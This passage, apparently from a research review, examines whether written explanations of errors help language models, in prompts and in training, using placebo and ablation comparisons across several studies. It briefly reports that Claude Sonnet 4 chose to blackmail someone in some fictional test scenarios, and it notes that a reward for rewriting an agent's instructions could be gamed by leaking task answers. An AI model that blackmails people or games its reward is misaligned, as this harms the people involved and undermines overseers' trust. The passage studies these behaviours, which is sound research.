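In the four-condition test's terms, most of the benefit looks like a form effect, and the content effect is close to zero. It is unclear why rows of symbols should help an agent use a website. Zhao and colleagues suggest that having a block of text there may be enough, and when they took measurements inside Qwen3 models, they also found that lessons had little influence.

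The experiment could easily have missed a modest content effect, though. Each site has between 106 and 187 tasks. With success rates near 45%, the difference between two independent conditions has a margin of error of about 10 points at the largest site and 13 at the smallest, so no single site could reliably detect an eight-point benefit from the content. Repeated results across four sites and four models are more convincing than any one comparison, but they don't show that the content didn't help.

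These lessons also differ from error explanations, because ReasoningBank draws on successes as well as failures and its advice has to be general enough to apply to a new task. In Renze and Guven's experiment, general advice helped little more than the verdict alone, and Zhao and colleagues attribute part of their result to vague lessons. A specific diagnosis of a failure, used on the next attempt at the same task, might have a larger content effect.

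### What an unchanged success rate can hide

Zhao and colleagues define faithfulness in terms of the agent's behaviour, but they mostly report its success rate, which can stay the same even when the agent behaves quite differently. For example, a lesson might make the agent pass ten tasks it would have failed and fail ten it would have passed, without changing the success rate.

Their own examples suggest that lessons do sometimes change what an agent does. They collected tasks that an agent solved without lessons but failed with them, and sorted the failures into three types. In one type, the lesson distracted the agent from what the user wanted. In another, the agent followed a routine that didn't fit the current page. In the third, it drew a conclusion without checking it.

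The mix of failure types differed between models. Distraction accounted for 62–79% of these failures with Qwen3-32B, depending on the site, but 19–45% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On map tasks, half of Gemini's failures were premature conclusions. These shares may be based on small samples, since Gemini's percentages for map tasks are consistent with as few as 16 failures.

In one case, a user wanted the names and prices of Anker chargers in the online shop. The agent had a lesson on handling incomplete search results. It typed the search term, saw unrelated products, and reported that there were no Anker chargers. Without the lessons, the agent pressed Enter after typing the term and found several. The lesson seems to have given the agent a reason to stop early, which a row of meaningless symbols could not have done.

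Another example is also hard to judge. A user asked how much refund to expect for an order cancelled in 2022, including shipping. One of the lessons advised against opening an order's details if the total was already visible. The agent cited this advice, skipped the details page and gave the total for an order dated October 2022. Without lessons, the agent opened the details of order 170 and gave its total with shipping. The evaluation marked only the second answer as correct. But order 170 is dated May 2023 in another of Zhao and colleagues' examples, so it can't have been cancelled in 2022. The lesson clearly affected what the agent did, but it may not have caused the failure. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to label outcomes in ReasoningBank, and mistakes like this would add noise.

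These cases can't show how often lessons do harm, because some of the failures may be due to chance. Removing the lessons lowered overall success, so they must have helped on more tasks than they harmed. To find out whether agents ignore the lessons' content, researchers would have to compare the agents' actions on each task with the real lessons and with the replacements.

### A placebo for failed code

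İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, ran a placebo test on attempts that had just failed. Three small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, wrote Python programs. İşcan selected 290 cases in which a model had written eight programs for a problem and none had passed the visible tests. The cases cover 202 problems, because more than one model failed on some of them.

The model made four new attempts at every case under each condition. A case counted as solved if at least one of the four programs passed both the visible tests and a set of hidden ones. Some prompts listed up to six visible tests that the earlier program had failed, with the input and the correct output. Because this information came from a test program, the experiment measures the value of accurate outside information about an error rather than that of a model's own diagnosis.

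The placebo was a list of generic programming requirements, with as many bullet points as the real list of failed tests. Both lists appeared below the failed program, in the same template. İşcan later added a condition in which the prompt contained only the message that the solution had failed and a request for a corrected, different one.

| Added to the task in the prompt | Cases solved out of 290 |
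|---|---|
| Nothing (plain retry) | 26 |
| Failure message | 23 |
| Failed tests | 15 |
| Failed program and failure message | 8 |
| Failed program, failure message and generic bullets (placebo) | 11 |
| Failed program, failure message and failed tests | 26 |

Showing a model its failed program without any test results worked less well than starting again. Starting again solved 25 cases that showing the program alone did not, while the reverse happened in seven, a net difference of 18. Adding the failed tests eliminated that difference. Adding the failed tests also solved 15 more cases than adding the placebo. The placebo solved only three more than the program alone, which could easily be chance.

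With the failure message as the verdict, these counts split the total benefit over plain retry as follows:

$$\underbrace{26 - 26}_{E - R} = \underbrace{(23 - 26)}_{V - R} + \underbrace{(11 - 23)}_{P - V} + \underbrace{(26 - 11)}_{E - P}$$

The content effect is 15 cases, but the total benefit is zero, because the gain from using real test results instead of generic bullets only cancelled the harm done by the rest of the prompt. A researcher who compared only these two conditions would have reported a clear success, although a model with no memory did just as well.

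The middle term, a loss of 12 cases, doesn't isolate the effect of form, because the placebo prompt contains the failed program and the verdict prompt doesn't. Most of the loss may come from the program. It may also come from the prompt's length, since prompts with the failed program averaged about 1,290 characters, compared with 406 for plain retry. İşcan didn't test harmless text of the same length.

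The content effect also has more than one possible source, because a failed test both identifies an error and clarifies the task by giving the correct output for a particular input. The models don't seem to have merely written programs to fit those examples. When they had seen failed tests, 26 of the 35 programs that passed the visible tests also passed the hidden ones, compared with 26 of 42 for plain retry.

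The two prompts tied at 26, but with each one the model solved 20 cases that it missed with the other. An unchanged success rate can therefore hide different behaviour, although two runs of plain retry would also differ to some extent.

The prompt with failed tests produced 17 of its 26 successes in the first two rounds, while plain retry produced eight. Bai and colleagues saw a similar pattern on ALFWorld, where reflections mainly made success come sooner. But newly solved cases under plain retry rose from four in the first round to 11 in the last, even though its chance of success is the same in every round. That rise must be luck, so the early lead of the prompt with failed tests may be partly luck too.

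### How far the coding result holds

İşcan had seen the same two main net differences of 18 in an earlier run, and found them again with entirely new output. But both runs used the same 290 cases, so they don't show that the result extends to other problems.

A separate sample of 60 cases did not support the content effect. The model solved one case with the failed tests that it missed with the placebo, and three with the placebo that it missed with the failed tests. This reverses the effect, but it is based on only four cases. The other two differences kept their direction but shrank to one case each.

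İşcan also looked for cases where feedback might beat plain retry. In the main sample, test results seemed more useful when an earlier program had passed at least a third of the visible tests. The prompt with failed tests led plain retry by ten among these 109 cases, and trailed by eight among the 159 cases where no program had passed any test. This pattern is plausible, since details about an error should help most when the program is nearly right, but İşcan noticed it only after seeing the results.

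A new run on 69 of the nearly right cases tested the idea. The prompt with failed tests beat plain retry by six cases, which is suggestive but not statistically significant, and beat the placebo by only one. İşcan then tried richer feedback, which showed the program's actual output beside the correct output and reported any crashes, and it also beat its placebo by one case.

The content effect of 15 therefore comes from one set of cases and shrank to almost nothing in the follow-ups. The follow-ups were small, and İşcan hadn't registered them in advance, so they don't overturn the original result, but they make it hard to say how much accurate test results help models of this size. Larger models might use them better, since Olausson and colleagues found that GPT-4 repaired programs more often with human explanations than with its own.

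### How quoting an error can make it likelier

The harm done by the failed program is easier to explain than the mixed results for the feedback. İşcan suggests that a model's new attempts stay too close to a program it can see, but didn't measure this. Gumaan measured it, using tool calls and small programs.

Gumaan calls the measure corrective gain. Let $C$ be the transcript before a model makes a bad call $a$, and let $C'$ be the same transcript with the call and its error message added. The expression $\pi(a \mid C)$ is the probability that the model writes $a$ next. The corrective gain is

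$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C')$$

A positive gain means that the record of the failure makes the model less likely to repeat the call. Gumaan found a negative gain in all six models, averaging −17.4 on tool calls. This is about −1 per token, so the odds of each token in the call rose by a factor of about 2.8. The model's most probable output never matched the bad call exactly before the failure, but it did in 19% of cases afterwards.

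The next step separates copying from meaning. Let $C_0$ be the transcript with Gumaan's neutral acknowledgement in place of the error message. Then

$$-G = \underbrace{\log \pi(a \mid C_0) - \log \pi(a \mid C)}_{\text{copying}} + \underbrace{\log \pi(a \mid C') - \log \pi(a \mid C_0)}_{\text{meaning}}$$

The copying term measures the effect of the call's presence alone. The meaning term measures the added effect of the software's report that the call failed, and it would be negative if that report made the model less likely to repeat the call. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on tool calls, copying contributed 9.9 and meaning contributed 4.0. The error message made the bad call slightly more likely, perhaps because it repeated the names of the tool and the argument.

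The result was slightly different for program repair, which Gumaan tested on three of the six models. The error messages made the models less likely to repeat the faulty program, so the models could apparently read them to some extent. But copying had a far larger effect in the opposite direction.

A language model predicts each token from the text so far, and text that has already appeared often appears again. Some components of these models match the current passage to a similar earlier one and raise the probability of whatever came next in the earlier one. Once a model starts writing a call similar to the failed one, these components make it more likely to copy the rest of the failed call. In these models, the error message was too weak to prevent this.

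Gumaan used a placebo to test whether any failure in the transcript would make any plausible call more likely. The placebo transcript recorded the failure of a different wrong call, along with that call's own error message. In the two models used for this test, the ordinary failure record had raised the log-probability of the bad call by about 19 on average. The log-probability was 13.7 lower with the placebo than with the ordinary record, so most of the rise depended on the exact call. Some of the remaining rise may also be copying, because the placebo call shared much of its wording with the bad one.

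Neither a longer error message that named the correct argument nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls measurably reduced the probability that the model would repeat a failed call. Quoting the failed call a second time inside the error message roughly doubled that probability. The model was even more likely to repeat a call that had failed twice.

Removing the quotation had a much larger effect. When the software described the failure without reproducing the call, about 76% of the rise disappeared across the six models. In the two models from the placebo test, a bare note that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well as the description. The diagnosis doesn't seem to have helped models avoid repeating the failed call, though they may still need it to find the right one.

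Gumaan didn't test self-written explanations, but they could easily have the same problem. A model that writes "I should not have called this tool with this argument" puts the failed call back into its own prompt. Copying may also be why one agent in Bai and colleagues' WebShop test kept buying the same salt. One selected case can't establish that copying was the cause.

### Fewer repeats without more success

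A lower probability of repeating an error doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Gumaan let Qwen2.5-0.5B work freely on 24 office tasks and varied the handling of failed calls. The model always produced its most probable output.

| Handling of the failed call | Tasks solved | Failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier one |
|---|---|---|
| Left in the transcript | 42% | 31% |
| Left in, with an instruction not to repeat it | 58% | 24% |
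| Replaced by a description of the failure | 33% | 16% |
| Deleted | 33% | 80% |
| Left in, with software that blocks exact repeats | 42% | 8% |

Blocking repeated calls sharply reduced repeats but solved no additional tasks. In one run, the blocked model kept the bad call and added pieces of the error message to it as a new argument. Instructing the model not to repeat a call raised success by four tasks without clearly reducing repeats. Gumaan doesn't know why. The instruction contains no information about any particular error, so its benefit can't come from a diagnosis.

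In Gumaan's experiment, deleting the failure from the prompt produced the most repeats, which seems to contradict İşcan's result that plain retry did best. The results probably differ because İşcan's models sampled at a temperature of 0.8, whereas Gumaan's model usually produced the same call whenever it saw the same prompt.

This may also explain why explanations reduced repeats in Bai and colleagues' ALFWorld experiment. The reflection changed the prompt for each new attempt, and the prompt didn't include the transcript of the failed run. Gumaan's results suggest that almost any text could have the same effect, provided it doesn't quote the failed action. A mismatched reflection would test this, but Bai and colleagues didn't include one.

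It is uncertain how much of this applies to larger models. Within each model family Gumaan tested, the larger model showed a weaker effect, mainly because it copied less. A straight line fitted to the results would reach zero effect at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to anywhere from 20 to 79 billion. Gumaan advises against relying on a projection so far beyond the models tested.

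## Training with explanations compared with training on corrections alone

Training on an explanation changes a model's weights, so the explanation can also influence the model when it is no longer in the prompt. The simplest test is to train one model on corrections with explanations and another on the same corrections without them, then give both models new problems. The two training sets should otherwise match, including in length, because more training text can improve a model by itself. In most studies of this kind, a stronger model wrote the explanations, so the studies test whether explanations make good training material, but not whether a model can learn from its own explanations.

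### Explaining right answers and explaining wrong ones

Researchers first used this design with explanations of correct answers. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023) had a large model explain its answers, then trained much smaller T5 models on both the answers and the explanations. Models trained only on the answers often had to be larger or use more data to do as well. On ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, a T5 model trained with explanations on half of the available unlabelled examples beat a model 45 times its size.

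Reasons for a correct answer show the work that the model will have to do at test time, while an error explanation describes a wrong solution that the model may never produce again. For example, if a problem asks for the total number of marbles in three jars, the first might hold 80, the second twice that and the third a quarter of the first. The reason for the correct answer is that 80, 160 and 20 add up to 260. The error explanation is that the solver left out the first jar and got 180. That explanation could help with a new problem only if the model learns something more general from it, such as to check that a total includes everything.

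Training on mistakes doesn't require explanations. In *Can LLMs Learn from Previous Mistakes?*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2024) report that training on solutions tagged only as correct or incorrect improved the models' reasoning. So if a model improves after training on explained mistakes, the improvement may come from the mistakes themselves.

### Taking GPT-4's corrections apart

The marble problem comes from An, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner*. They collected wrong solutions from several models and had GPT-4 correct each one by identifying the mistaken step, explaining why it was wrong, and giving a corrected solution. They kept only the corrections that reached the right answer, then trained a model to write the correction when given the problem and the wrong solution. At test time, the model solved new problems, with no wrong solutions to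 correct or explain.

Adding corrections to training data made up of worked solutions raised accuracy in all 25 combinations of five models and five test sets. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, adding about 13,000 corrections to 32,000 worked solutions raised LLaMA-2-70B's accuracy from 81.4% to 83.5%.

An and colleagues then checked whether the extra text was responsible. They extracted the corrected solution from each correction and used it as an ordinary worked solution, so that both training sets had 45,000 examples. Four of the five models still did better with the full corrections. When the researchers also matched the number of training tokens, full corrections led on GSM8K by 1.4 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 1.5 for LLaMA-2-13B. Both leads are small, since 1.4 points is about 18 of the 1,319 test problems and the margin of error for two independent models is about three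 points either way. The researchers also reported the best of 20 saved versions of each model, which adds some luck to every score. The agreement among four of the five models is more convincing than any one score.

The matched comparison drops the wrong solution, the mistaken step and the explanation together. To separate the effects of the correction's parts, An and colleagues retrained LLaMA-2-70B with one part omitted at a time. Accuracy fell significantly when either the corrected solution or the explanation was omitted, but omitting the mistaken step mattered less. They suggest that the other two parts already show where the mistake is.

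This is fairly direct evidence that error explanations can improve training. However, dropping the explanations shortens every correction, so the model trained without them also had less text to learn from, and An and colleagues don't describe controlling for this in this last test. Training on placebo explanations of the same length would have shown how much the difference mattered. The result also differs from Alazraki and colleagues' finding that explanations added little to prompts that already contained both the wrong and correct solutions.

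GPT-4 wrote these explanations for weaker models. Explanations that models wrote of their own errors would have been hard to collect in 2023. When GPT-4 tried to correct wrong solutions to competition problems, it reached the right answer for only 8.0% of its own, compared with 37.5% of LLaMA-2-70B's. GPT-4's failures were probably on harder problems, which would explain some of the gap.

### Critiques that never enter the training data

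In *Constitutional AI* (2022), a model answers a request, writes a critique explaining how its answer is harmful, and revises the answer. The training data includes the revised answers but not the critiques, so a critique can affect the weights only by changing the revision.

The researchers tested whether the critique was necessary by having models revise their answers without first writing one. They scored the revisions for harmlessness with a preference model, which predicts which answers people would prefer. Small models wrote better revisions after a critique, but the critique made no noticeable difference for large models. The 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers.

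A large model may be able to identify what is wrong with a harmful answer when asked only to revise it, in which case a critique adds nothing. Comparing revisions made with and without critiques doesn't directly measure the effect on models trained on those revisions. But if critiques don't make the training data less harmful, they probably don't make the trained model less harmful either.

The researchers kept critiques in their main method partly because the critiques might make the model's reasoning more transparent. That benefit is doubtful for the large model. If its revisions were about as good without critiques, a reader could learn little from an inaccurate critique about why the answer changed.

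### Repairing proofs with and without explanations

Wang, Chess and colleagues ran a larger, more recent comparison in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026). Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs, with software that checks every step. The researchers made about 260,000 broken proofs by altering correct ones. Most often, they replaced a theorem with a similar one that didn't apply, or a tactic (a command that carries out a proof step) with an unsuitable one.

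DeepSeek-V3 explained each error in a set of broken Lean proofs and suggested a fix. Three smaller models were then trained to take a broken proof and Lean's error message and write the explanation, the fix and the corrected proof, in that order. Other copies of the same models were trained to write only the corrected proof. The test used 1,835 broken proofs of theorems that weren't in the training data, with one attempt at each.

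| Model | Before training | Trained to explain and repair | Trained only to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.1% | 27.4% | 31.2% |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 11.1% | 31.9% | 36.9% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 15.5% | 34.6% | 36.7% |

All three models repaired more proofs when they trained without explanations. Wang and colleagues also trained the two 8-billion-parameter models on one type of error at a time. Explanations lowered the score in seven of those eight comparisons and made no difference in the other. The 1,835 test proofs come from only 200 original theorems, so the sizes of the differences are less certain than they would be if the proofs were independent, but the direction is consistent.

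More training text can't explain this result, because the models that did worse had more text per example and the same limit on training steps. One possible reason is that learning to explain left less of that limited training for learning to repair. Wang and colleagues also kept the version of each model that best predicted held-out training text. For the models that explain, that text includes explanations, so the version they kept may not have been the best at repair.

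The explanations may also mislead the model that writes them. For most of the errors, DeepSeek could see the intended theorem or tactic when it wrote the training explanations. At test time, a trained model has to diagnose the error itself and then write a proof based on that diagnosis, so a wrong diagnosis may lead to a wrong proof. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of explanations on the weights during training with their effect in context when the model writes a proof. Having the models trained with explanations write only the proof would isolate the effect on the weights.

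### Giving the explanation to a second model

Although explanations lowered Qwen's own score, they seemed to help another model. Wang and colleagues gave DeepSeek broken proofs with explanations that Qwen had written. DeepSeek repaired 4% of the proofs when the explanations came from untrained Qwen and 29% when they came from the trained version.

Both results can be true because the two models start with different knowledge. Trained Qwen can apparently find many of the fixes without putting them into words, so writing an explanation has some downside and adds no new information. DeepSeek hasn't had that training, so the same explanation can give it information it lacks.

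Using a second model helps test what an explanation contains. A model that writes an explanation and then repairs a proof may succeed because of knowledge in its weights that the explanation leaves out. DeepSeek has no access to Qwen's weights, so it can benefit from Qwen's training only through the text. The untrained model's explanations serve as a rough control because they are about the same proofs and have a similar purpose. The 25-point gap between DeepSeek's results with the two sets of explanations is therefore good evidence that their content matters to DeepSeek.

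Part of the gap may come from bad explanations lowering DeepSeek's score, though. Wang and colleagues report that DeepSeek did better with the trained model's explanations than either model did alone, but they don't give DeepSeek's score without an explanation. If that score is well above 4%, the untrained model's explanations were misleading DeepSeek.

Trained Qwen's text could also have helped DeepSeek by giving it the answer. Theorem and tactic errors make up 83% of the dataset, and for these the suggested fix names the correct replacement. If trained Qwen learned to write such fixes and DeepSeek saw them, DeepSeek only had to follow an instruction. DeepSeek's 29% repair rate is close to the 27.4% that trained Qwen achieved by itself, which is about what we'd expect if DeepSeek was mostly applying Qwen's solutions.

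The dataset's tactic errors offer a way to reduce this problem, because the instructions required DeepSeek-V3 to name the replacement only in the fix. Giving a second model just the explanations of those errors would be a much better test of whether a diagnosis helps.

### Rewarding an explanation when the retry succeeds

The training described so far taught models to imitate explanations. In *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025) instead had a model learn from explanations it wrote itself. A program checks the model's first answer to each task, and if the answer fails, the model explains what went wrong and tries again. If the retry succeeds, the explanation is rewarded, but the answer is not directly rewarded.

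The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same thing. Here, the model writes $K$ explanations $e_1, \dots, e_K$ of the same failure $f$, and $r_i$ is 1 if the retry with $e_i$ succeeds and 0 otherwise. Leaving out scaling and other details, the change to the weights is proportional to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} (r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla \log \pi(e_i \mid f)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward and $\pi(e_i \mid f)$ is the probability of writing $e_i$ after that failure. An explanation becomes more likely if its retry did better than average. If all the retries succeed or all fail, there is no difference to learn from.

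Bensal and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In function calling, the model must choose a software tool and give it exactly the right inputs. In Countdown, it combines three or four numbers into an equation with a given result. The table shows six of the ten models they trained. The second-attempt scores include tasks that the model solved on the first attempt.

| Task and model | First attempt, before training | Second attempt, before training | First attempt, after training | Second attempt, after training |
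|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling, Qwen2-1.5B | 32.6% | 34.8% | 48.6% | 52.9% |
| Function calling, Qwen2-7B | 66.4% | 69.4% | 72.2% | 77.3% |
| Function calling, Llama-3.1-8B | 64.9% | 70.9% | 68.7% | 74.9% |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.0% | 10.2% | 34.9% | 45.0% |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 38.0% | 41.6% | 50.3% |
| Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2% | 4.6% | 8.8% | 17.8% |

Most of the improvement appears on the first attempt, before the model has written any explanation. Across the four function-calling models, training raised the second-attempt score by an average of 9.0 points and the first-attempt score by 7.8. Across the six Countdown models, the average gains were 16.0 points on the second attempt and 12.3 on the first. Training therefore mainly made the models better at the task itself, and only a minority of the gain came from more effective retries.

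After training, the success rate of retries on Countdown rose for all ten models. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, solved 15% of the problems it had first failed, up from 9% before training. But a model that has become better at Countdown should also do better when it retries without an explanation, which Bensal and colleagues didn't test. We therefore can't tell how much of the increase is due to better explanations.

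It is less obvious why rewarding explanations should improve first attempts. Bensal and colleagues suggest that the training may have improved the models' reasoning in general, but their other results don't support this well. Models trained on Countdown scored about the same as before on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems, and some scored slightly lower. Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, fell from 84.2% to 82.1% on GSM8K.

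A simpler possibility is that the explanations contain material useful for the task itself. A model that writes "use every number exactly once" after a failure is restating a rule, and it will follow that rule more often if training makes such sentences more likely. It might also work out part of the solution in its explanation, in which case the reward would train it to solve the problem. Bensal and colleagues show one example in which the explanation became shorter and more general after training. This fits restated rules better than partial solutions, but one selected example is weak evidence.

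Their study also has no comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems. If rewarding correct first attempts produced the same gain, the explanations would be unnecessary. Rewarding placebo explanations in the same way would be an even better control, because it would show whether the model has to write about its error at all.

### Adding explanations to ordinary reinforcement learning

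*ReGRPO* (Zhang and Shou, 2026) includes a comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning. Zhang and Shou trained a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text and uses tools such as web search. Each explanation must include the type of error, a quotation from the tool's output as evidence, and a proposed fix. In one example, a user asks how many calories are in a smoothie, but the model asks its image tool about the table and gets a description of a cutting board. The explanation lists the error type as attention to the wrong object, with the description of the cutting board as evidence and a question about the smoothie as the fix.

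Zhang and Shou first trained the model on explanations that GPT-4o wrote after being given the correct action. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on explanations and corrections that it generated itself. They tested several versions on GTA, a set of 229 tasks with images, and on GAIA.

| Version | GTA | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on successful runs | 53.85% | 16.97% |
| Trained on failures with explanations and corrections | 58.59% | 19.03% |
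| Successful runs, then reinforcement learning on actions alone | 64.51% | 18.92% |
| Explained failures, then reinforcement learning with free-form explanations | 65.34% | 21.38% |
| Explained failures, then reinforcement learning with structured explanations | 67.66% | 23.35% |

On GTA, reinforcement learning without explanations accounted for 10.7 of the 13.8 points gained. Free-form explanations added only 0.8 points, or about two of the 229 tasks, and the structured format added another 2.3.

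Explanations seem to matter more on GAIA, but the overall scores that Zhang and Shou report don't fit their scores for its three difficulty levels. Overall, the free-form version leads the action-only version by 2.5 points. By level, it leads by 0.47 points on the easiest tasks, trails by 0.10 on the middle ones and leads by 0.33 on the hardest. No weighting of the levels could produce an overall lead above 0.47 points. By the same reasoning, structured explanations can lead the action-only version by at most 2.2 points, not the 4.4 in the overall scores.

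The versions with explanations also differ from the action-only version in other ways. The action-only version never trained on failures and their corrections. The versions with explanations could also correct a step at test time when a tool returned an error or the model seemed unsure, which the action-only version probably couldn't do. Testing a version with the same failures, corrections and ability to correct steps at test time, but no explanation between failure and correction, would isolate the effect of the explanations. Until someone does that, the small gains on GTA and GAIA are an upper estimate of what the explanations contributed.

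### Whether these rewards favour true explanations

Rewarding successful retries often discourages false diagnoses, because a model that misunderstands its error may repeat it or make a new one. But the reward applies to the whole explanation. If the model in the mug example had been trained this way, its success would have reinforced both the useful location, "desk 1", and the remark about looking for the lamp first, which the model then ignored.

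The risk of leakage is also greater when training replays the same task. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026), a model reviews a batch of an agent's attempts and rewrites the agent's instructions. The model's reward is the agent's average score when the agent repeats that batch under the new instructions. The model is prompted to give advice that will help with future tasks, but instructions containing the answers to the tasks in the batch would earn the model a high reward.

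Zhang and Shou's optional reward comes closer to checking the explanation itself:

$$R = S - 0.1\,C + 0.3\,V$$

Here $S$ is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 otherwise, $C$ grows with the length of the explanation, and $V$ is a score between 0 and 1. Half of $V$ depends on whether the quoted evidence appears in the failed tool's output and the model's new action matches the stored correction. The rest depends on the new action and the final success. Adding $V$ raised accuracy by 0.8 points on GTA and 0.7 on GAIA.

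This formula rewards explanations that refer to something real, which improves on rewarding success alone, but it doesn't check whether the diagnosis is correct. If the model had blamed the smoothie failure on an invalid file path, while quoting the same words and making the same correction, it would have earned essentially the same reward. The quotation also adds at most 0.15 to the reward, compared with 1 for success.

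Researchers could check the diagnoses fairly easily with this data, because the errors are artificial and each has a known type. They could compare the type given in each diagnosis with the true type, before and after reinforcement learning. If task accuracy rose but the diagnoses became no more accurate, the reward would be favouring text for its usefulness rather than its truth.

Rewarding success may not even preserve the ability to write useful explanations. *R³L* (2026), which describes another method based on explained retries, reports that this ability degraded in some earlier methods. Extra training on successful corrections prevented the decline. This training still selects explanations by their results, so it doesn't ensure that they are true.

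### Stated reasons in alignment training

Researchers have made similar comparisons in alignment training, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, but there the explanations are of good behaviour instead of errors. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could, for example, blackmail someone to reach its goal. The model misbehaved in 22% of them. Training on examples of an assistant behaving well reduced the rate to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, training reduced the rate to about 3%.

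The results were similar when Kutasov and colleagues limited every dataset to 8,000 conversations. This limit equalized the number of examples but not their length or quality. The researchers produced the second kind of example by giving the model extra instructions, which may have improved its responses in other ways.

However, reasons don't seem to substitute for examples. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), researchers trained models on documents about the behaviour they wanted. The training became less effective in both models they tested when they replaced demonstrations of certain rules with the same amount of text describing models that followed those rules.

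A smaller experiment includes a placebo control, which most of these studies lack. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics answers with boxed final results, then asked it questions on other subjects. The model boxed 10.3% of its answers to those questions. When every training answer also included a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%.

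De la Fuente and Conmy then replaced that sentence with an irrelevant one that only described the question as part of a larger set, and the model still boxed 62.5% of its answers. So the irrelevant sentence produced 52 of the 84 points gained, and the content of the original sentence added the other 32. Other irrelevant sentences worked less well, with rates as low as 21.5%, and they have no explanation for why any of these sentences worked.

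## Corrupting the explanations in the training data

Removing explanations from the training data also shortens it, so researchers can instead damage the explanations and keep the amount of text fixed. They shuffle the words, swap explanations between examples or replace them with random words, and then test the trained model on new problems. If the score is the same as with intact explanations, whatever the damage destroyed didn't contribute to the model's improvement.

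### Explanations before and after the answer

The effect of corrupting an explanation depends on whether it comes before or after the answer. In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) trained three small models on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. (CoT stands for chain of thought, reasoning that a model writes out step by step.) A larger model, Mistral-7B, wrote the explanations, which give reasons for the correct answer and don't diagnose errors. Wadhwa and colleagues put the explanations before the answer in some training sets and after it in others, then repeated the training with the words of each explanation shuffled.

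| Test set | Model | No explanation | Before the answer | Before, shuffled | After the answer | After, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | GPT-2 | 63.1% | 67.2% | 34.6% | 70.9% | 69.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | Phi-1.5 | 67.8% | 70.8% | 19.4% | 72.6% | 72.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 70.6% | 25.8% | 72.6% | 71.1% |
| OpenbookQA | GPT-2 | 60.2% | 69.7% | 41.6% | 70.3% | 70.2% |
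| OpenbookQA | Phi-1.5 | 56.8% | 63.5% | 38.8% | 72.5% | 69.5% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2B | 58.2% | 65.9% | 35.2% | 68.9% | 67.3% |
| QuaRel | GPT-2 | 59.1% | 66.3% | 32.9% | 71.0% | 70.6% |
| QuaRel | Phi-1.5 | 76.8% | 80.0% | 45.3% | 81.4% | 81.0% |
| QuaRel | Gemma-2B | 73.4% | 74.9% | 20.5% | 78.2% | 76.5% |

Shuffling the explanations lowered scores by an average of 37 points when they came before the answer and about one point when they came after it. Models trained with shuffled explanations after the answer still scored seven points higher than models trained without explanations.

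A language model writes from left to right, so the order determines what the answer can depend on. Let $x$ be the question, $e$ the explanation and $y$ the answer. With the explanation first, training raises

$$\log p(e \mid x) + \log p(y \mid x, e)$$

At test time, the model writes an explanation and then answers with that explanation in its context. If it learned from shuffled text, it writes shuffled text, and its answer depends on that text.

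With the explanation last, training raises

$$\log p(y \mid x) + \log p(e \mid x, y)$$

The researchers can now read the model's answer before it writes an explanation, so the explanation can't have caused that answer. Training on explanations can still change the answer, because the same weights produce both. For example, one question asks whether a nerd or a bodybuilder could pitch a baseball faster, and the explanation mentions strength. Training the model to predict the word "strength" there reinforces its association between bodybuilders and strength, which also helps it answer the question. Shuffling the explanation leaves the word "strength" in the training text.

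Wadhwa and colleagues tested this account by keeping only the words of each explanation that most influenced the answer, as measured inside a trained model. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-2 scored 71.3% with those words in order and 71.2% with them shuffled, both slightly higher than with whole explanations. When the words were instead picked with Word2Vec, a method based on how similarly words are used, it scored only 63.8%, about the same as with no explanation. So the improvement here depended on which words were kept, not on grammar or the order of the argument.

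The collapse in the explanation-first models probably overstates how much they relied on reasoning. Gemma-2B scored 20.5% on QuaRel, where guessing between the two options would score about 50%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Wadhwa and colleagues saw this failure when they blanked out most of the words in the explanations instead of shuffling them. The trained models wrote long runs of blanks and often hit the length limit before answering.

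The order could matter for error explanations too, as in Wang and colleagues' proof-repair models, which wrote the explanation before the proof.

### Explanations from other examples

Shuffling the words of an explanation still leaves the relevant words in place. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, removed those too by giving each training example an explanation that people had written for a different example. The models had to judge whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One explanation was that a family can't be playing in the tide and sitting down to dinner at the same time. In all versions, the explanation came after the answer.

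Ross and colleagues tested whether explanations discourage shortcuts. In their training data, words such as "sleeping" and "nobody" often appear in contradictions, so a model can score well by using those words alone. They trained BART-large, a model of about 400 million parameters, on 1,000 examples and averaged the results of five runs.

| Test set | Accuracy without explanations | Change with real explanations | Change with mismatched explanations |
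|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test questions | 84.6% | +1.1 | −0.6 |
| Questions edited by people to change the answer | 71.2% | +1.8 | −2.1 |
| Questions on which word shortcuts fail | 73.8% | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| HANS, a test of shortcuts based on sentence structure | 50.2% | +0.4 | +0.9 |

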